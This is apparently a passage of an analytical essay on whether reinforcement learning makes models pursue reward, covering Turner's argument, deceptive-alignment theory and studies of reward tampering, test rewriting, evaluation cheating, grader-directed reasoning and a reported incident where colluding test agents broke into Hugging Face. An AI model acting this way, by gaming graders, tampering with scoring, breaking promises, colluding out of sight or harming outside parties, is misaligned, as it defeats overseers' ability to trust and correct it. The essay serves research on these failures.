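The essay ends with an appendix about the source of the mistake. Turner looked through the top Google Scholar results for "reinforcement learning" and quoted passages that he read as presenting reward as the agent's goal. He claimed that many authorities and textbooks confidently assert this with little or no evidence. Byrnes had earlier remarked that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if reinforcement learning agents made plans to maximize future reward. Turner thought the problem went beyond sloppy talk. He had written his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement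 learning and had himself believed that agents try to get reward.

Turner's account is the most direct version of the origin claim, and he has the training to judge it. But it is testimony about one person's education, and the quotations support it unevenly. The 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes a long-run measure of reinforcement. Here the agent does the finding and the policy is what it finds, so the sentence describes the learning algorithm and does not specify the policy's goal. Another quoted passage says that animals learn to choose actions "to obtain rewards and avoid punishments", which does sound like a description of their purpose. Turner also opened his essay with Sutton and Barto's definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which could describe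 either the learning or the learner's aim.

One commenter defended all the quotations as correct, arguing that maximizing reward is the agent's job in the sense that researchers would replace a training algorithm that failed to do it if they thought another could. In the commenter's account of the field, people design a reward that encourages good behaviour, and the agent maximizes it. This defence is fair, but it also shows how the quotations mislead, because it switches from the training algorithm to "the agent" partway through.

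Two other commenters made the inference that worried Turner. One insisted that reward must "by definition" be what reinforcement learning agents optimize for, and that an agent that optimizes for anything else isn't a reinforcement learning agent, citing how people in the field use the word. Another also thought it true by definition that an AI takes whatever actions maximize its reward, but argued from serotonin, dopamine and the engineered dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park*. The same belief can therefore rest on the vocabulary of reinforcement learning or on popular biology, though two forum comments are too few to establish how common either source is.

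Pope had said he was dismayed that a community proud of its reasoning had completely missed the reading of reward as a multiplier on updates. Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021, disputed this in the 2024 discussion. He remembered people explaining policy gradients that way in 2016 or 2017, and he had put the explanation on his own teaching slides. He said that anyone who programs such an algorithm from scratch sees it immediately. He thought people knew the update rule but still confused a policy that training has optimized for X with one that is optimal for X, or with one that chooses its actions by reference to X.

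He remembered several reasons why they did so:

- Researchers at MIRI studied ideal agents because they thought it would be hard to understand real ones without understanding those first, and some people then lost sight of the difference.
- Many expected powerful future systems to be closer to optimal agents than to the systems of the day.
- The most celebrated programs of the mid-2010s, such as AlphaGo and DeepMind's Atari player, contained a component that picked actions by estimated reward, and many people thought advanced AI would work the same way.
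- Many pioneers of reinforcement learning talked about their own algorithms in these terms, which Chan, like Turner, traced to control theory.

He added that "optimizing for", "optimized for" and "optimal for" are easy to mix up in conversation.

This is one person's recollection from years later, but he was present, and he gives reasons, whereas the textbooks provide only wording. His reasons include the habits of reinforcement learning's pioneers, as the origin claim requires, but also the theory of ideal agents and a forecast of what powerful AI would be like. The forecast wasn't a confusion when people held it, since D reasonably describes a system that selects its actions by predicted reward. Chan considers the forecast wrong in hindsight because developers trained the leading language models with variants of policy gradients.

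### Who drew the distinction first

The distinction between what training rewards and what a trained system pursues was in print before Turner wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, calls the standard that training uses the base objective. If the trained system searches for good options by some standard of its own, that standard is the mesa-objective, and the problem of making the two agree is inner alignment. In the office example, the base objective is the total of the button presses, and the mesa-objective might be trash in the bin. *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an essay by Vladimir Mikulik, who also co-wrote the paper, distinguishes an agent that reward has optimized from an agent that optimizes for reward. Drexler published his version of the distinction the same year.

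Turner cited Mikulik's essay and said he went further, since he didn't think of reward as expressing a goal at all. The 2019 group found little new in his argument. One of them commented that *Risks from Learned Optimization* entirely contained the basic point, and that whether to call reward an "objective" was a matter of terminology. Hubinger wrote that the paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knew how to produce an agent that optimizes for a specified reward function. He granted that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake Turner described, but thought most serious ones had stopped by 2022.

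The group's best evidence was their own account of deception. In it, a model has acquired some other goal and understands that it is in training. It earns high reward on purpose so that the updates won't change its goal, then pursues that goal once training is over. This account makes sense only if reward works by strengthening whatever produced it, as Turner said. The 2019 paper used this point to warn about deception, while Turner used it to reassure readers about wireheading. The two conclusions are compatible, because a deceptive model doesn't want the reward button for its own sake. But together they show that if D is false, AI is safer only if the goals that replace reward are harmless.

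Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained system might not aim at its reward. Turner made the stronger claim that it probably wouldn't aim primarily at reward, and gave a mechanism. He was the first to make this stronger claim, which has since become harder to defend. His essay also reached people whom the earlier work had not. One reader could repeat the 2019 paper's terminology but understood the problem only after reading Turner.

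Turner thought it unlikely that most alignment researchers already understood his point while regularly writing things that suggested otherwise. Another participant offered a better explanation, which was that the people he talked to could state the distinction when asked but hadn't yet applied it to their other beliefs about alignment. That would explain why arguments that ignored the distinction continued after it appeared in print in 2019.

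### The dispute over Yoshua Bengio's slide

Turner later gave an example of the mistake from mainstream machine learning. In a retrospective on the essay, he described a talk at an alignment workshop by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner. Turner took one of Bengio's slides to mean that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. He challenged it during questions, and Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. They talked afterwards and Turner sent him the essay, but it didn't persuade him.

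A reader of the retrospective suggested that Bengio and Turner had misunderstood each other. Bengio might have meant that training searches for a policy that gets as much reward as possible, while Turner was denying that the resulting policy seeks reward, in which case both would be right. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking about the policies, particularly how they would behave in situations unlike their training. He also said that Bengio later seemed to clarify or retreat from the claim in a way that didn't fit the slides, which left Turner unsure what Bengio believed.

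We have only Turner's side of this, and a slide has little room for qualifications. His best evidence is the next slide, which cited the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on agents that intervene in the provision of their reward. That paper concerns what an agent will do, so it would be an odd source for a claim about the training process alone. But the citation also complicates Turner's account of where the mistake comes from. One of the most prominent researchers in machine learning supported the idea of reward seizure by citing an argument about a rational planner, co-written by the inventor of AIXI, and that argument depends on assumptions about planning rather than on the word "reward" in a textbook.

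Turner had a practical reason to pursue the matter. Bengio has considerable influence on AI policy, and Turner didn't want governments to distrust reinforcement learning because researchers happened to choose words like "reward" and "agent".

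## Whether trained models treat reward as a goal

Turner and Bengio disagreed about what trained policies do in situations unlike their training, and researchers can now test policies in such situations. The results bear on claim D, that a trained agent will itself aim at reward, and on claim E, that a capable agent with that aim will seize the reward process. The results can't show where the expectation of reward seizure came from, because they all came after the predictions.

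### Which choice would tell the motives apart

Suppose the supervisor returns to find the office robot holding down its own reward button. The robot may have a habit of going to that desk because doing so happened to earn reward in training. It may care about trash and want a high score so that the next update doesn't change it. Or it may want the reward for its own sake.

Turner's definition of a reward optimizer suggests testing the robot by offering it a choice between reward with no trash binned and trash binned with no reward. During training, a robot whose goal is to bin trash might still choose the reward to keep the updates from changing that goal. The supervisor should therefore repeat the offer after the updates have stopped, with the button still sending its number. She should also move the button to another desk, in case the robot has only learned the way to the old one.

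| Robot | While rewards still update it | After updates have stopped | If the button moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of pressing | Goes to the desk | Goes to the desk | Goes to the old desk |
| Cares about trash | Bins trash | Bins trash | Bins trash |
| Cares about trash and protects that goal | Presses | Bins trash | Looks for the button only during training |
| Cares about reward | Presses | Presses | Looks for the button |

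The table assumes that the robot believes what the supervisor tells it. Language models often seem not to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a conflict between grader and user for a test, and wrote its code the user's way. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output.)

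Some of the reasoning that language models write before answering mentions reward. But Turner points out that "to get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training data. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. His 2022 argument was only against the last of these. He also blames the common term "reward hacking" for confusion, since it covers both hard-coding the answers to a test and overwriting the program that scores it.

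### Models that could reach the button

In the best-known early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of the language model Claude in a series of environments that it could game, leading up to one where it could modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this as support for his view, since the reward function was obviously broken and the model almost never changed it.

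A robot that wanted button presses, saw an unguarded button and expected no penalty would surely press it more often than that. So the result counts against D for that model, provided it understood the opportunity. Still, the eight cases suggest that training on milder gaming can occasionally lead to tampering. As Turner says, the experiment tested only tampering. A model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without altering the reward function.

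Tampering becomes much more common when training rewards it directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models on three tasks and had them grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but an external measure set the reward. On the summary-writing task, reward rose to about 0.95 when the models' own grades set it, but accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy reached about 0.20 under external scoring.

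Part of this inflation did not depend on reward. On summaries, the grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Nothing in the self-graded condition rewarded a good summary, so the models weren't giving up good summaries to get reward. The update rule made high grades more frequent, just as it made the bandit robot press its button. One model, Mistral-7B, still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

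*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar setup for programming. The researchers gave a model write access to the program that tested its code, and during training the model replaced the checks with print statements that always pass. They granted this access to make the behaviour easy to study, and they don't claim that production systems work this way.

Tampering can even cost an agent reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents from scratch in a grid world where they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, each agent received a satisfaction reward based on three "needs", h₁ to h₃, which started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The total drive was

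D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and each step's satisfaction reward was the amount by which D fell. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to 0. Pressing it at the start earned 0.75. After that, growing needs cost the agent reward, and another press only won back what it had lost. Without reaching the goal, no agent could earn more than 0.75 in total, however often it pressed. Reaching the goal by the shortest path in a typical layout, about 17 steps, added roughly 0.98. The best plan was to press once at the start and then fetch the key, unlock the door and head for the goal, in some cases with a second press just before reaching it.

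Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. The agents that failed chose almost at random rather than consistently pressing the button. Metoyer considers this a failure of learning, and with a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents learned the task in every run. The failed agents left more than half of the reward uncollected, though someone who counted only their presses might have concluded that they wanted it.

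### High scores without the work

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, mostly get unearned scores in less direct ways. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. On its standard setup, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

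METR estimated the horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This is specification gaming, because the scorer still worked as designed. A model whose only goal was to submit the right answer, whatever its source, would do the same. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

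An incident in July 2026 came much closer to claim E. During an OpenAI computer-security evaluation, the agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote it, had predicted in her 2022 essay that training on flawed ratings would favour reward-seeking.

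About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already found out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer.

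The practical conditions for E were therefore largely in place. The agents knew that a process was scoring them, looked for ways to control it and harmed an outside company along the way. It is harder to say whether they valued the score. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which gives another cause for the behavior, that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. OpenAI traces the activity mainly to a research model that it had recently begun training with reinforcement learning, and the investigators call that model "highly persistent". An agent determined to finish its assignment, and able to finish only by getting a pass, has the same reason to study the scorer as an agent that values passing for its own sake.

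Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that unless it thought its score was already lost. Some of them did think so, so this evidence is as ambiguous as the rest.

### Reasoning about graders during training

If training makes models aim at reward, signs of this should appear during training. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Such reasoning became more common in safety tests and in difficult engineering tasks. In one test it increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer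 reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

The model's behaviour changed less than its reasoning. It searched for grading programs more often, but successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a survey, the rate of misbehaviour ended near its starting level. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the reasons for the misbehaviour can't be read directly from what the model wrote.

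Later training for release reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. The large drop may mean that the model stopped reasoning about graders, or only that it stopped writing that reasoning down.

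Researchers can look for unwritten reasoning in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that when it suppressed the internal representation of a grader in its model Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The representation had therefore been helping the model earn reward, and by Turner's own account of learning, reward strengthens thoughts of this kind.

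### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment that doesn't depend on what a model writes about its motives. In the office example, the supervisor would make two copies of the robot. She would convince one that the button rewards blue bags but she prefers black, and the other that the button rewards black bags but she prefers blue. If each copy uses the colour it thinks the button rewards, the robot is following the button rather than her. She has to tell each copy her own preference because a copy that had heard only that the button rewards blue might assume that she liked blue too.

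The real version used thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts for each belief. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another, and trained a second copy on the opposite. They chose styles that make no difference to quality, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure is

gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the alternative)

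with the other party always preferring the opposite of what the grader prefers. They applied the method to four stages of o3's training, again without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. (For these averages, the researchers used a logarithmic version of the gap, so that a habit already near 0 or 100 percent could still register a shift.)

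They then used honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

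The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as after learning that graders reward completion, so it may already have been acting on that assumption. A second test, about falsifying logs, showed a similar pattern.

The method also detected models that other people had trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to edit the files used to test their code. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

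This is the best evidence so far for something like D, because fixed habits alone wouldn't lead a model to switch its choices when the information about the grader changed. But it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the growth was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The study's definition of reward-seeking is also broader than Turner's, since it includes models that please the grader to achieve some other goal. Choosing the quotation marks that a grader likes doesn't interfere with the grader, so these results provide little evidence about E.

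### Reflex, means or goal

Some of Turner's critics consider the matter settled. They say that today's language models hack their rewards because they optimize reward. The hacking alone doesn't show that they do, for the reasons the office robot illustrates. The experiments on beliefs are stronger evidence, at least for some models in some settings.

People disagree about how far those settings extend. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and counts many everyday faults as reflexes. For example, a model may make its work look more successful than it is. If a user explains that he dislikes this, the model will readily agree and then do it again. A model pursuing his approval would adapt, but this one acts like the robot that keeps pressing a disconnected button.

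The essay accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants when they seem to be in a graded task, but denies that this explains their behaviour in ordinary use, where a model that always sought reward would be much less helpful than current models are. A researcher on the study of grader beliefs replied that models regularly cheat in ordinary programming work too. Another commenter proposed that the behaviour depends on the grader. If a model can guess what earns points, training favours pursuing them, but if the grader is too complex to guess, doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well. That seems plausible, and it would explain how one training run could produce both kinds of behaviour.

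It is also unclear whether models that do follow the grader treat its approval as a goal in itself. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the model is told to give one kind of number but also gets a hint that another kind earns reward. The late version of o3 from before safety training followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when warned in the prompt that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it wrote that the warning was probably a bluff.

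One reader thought this looked like a model that simply wants reward now, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would be careful not to expose itself. A researcher involved in the work answered that "we can't tell what it is". The model had not yet had any safety training, so it had no particular reason to think that exposure would lead to anything bad for it. The middle columns of the robot table describe a test that would distinguish these two motives, but the test works only if the model believes the tester. When asked such questions, this model mostly speculated at length about what the tester wanted it to think.

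### Turner's prediction

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides knowing about reward before reinforcement learning begins, models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs are always after it, and may act the part. He also thinks developers could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose. He still predicts that it won't happen spontaneously, and Turner has set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

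- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70 percent of the time and in diverse contexts.
- The behaviour came from standard training, not from instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

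None of the results above meets all three. The 87 percent rate of broken promises is over the threshold, but the model was choosing between honesty and finishing its task, and it did not interfere with the reward process. The models that rewrote their tests had learned in training to interfere with the reward process, but nobody offered them the task without the reward. The agents in the July incident tried to tamper with a scorer, but nobody measured what they would have chosen either.

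The conditions would exclude a model that seized its reward in a tenth of its tasks, far short of 70 percent, even though it would be a serious case of E. A model could also meet the conditions without valuing reward for its own sake, if it took the reward only to keep the next training update from changing some other goal.

Turner added a second, harder prediction about the cause. To disprove it, a result would also have to show that the behaviour doesn't come from imitating stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could reproduce the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists after such stereotypes are removed, or trace it to reinforcement learning alone. Without such a control, a model that seizes its reward might be doing so partly because people wrote for decades that it would. Metoyer's agents were trained on no text and tampered with their reward, but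 they wouldn't meet the condition for disproving Turner's first prediction, because they never learned to prefer anything reliably.
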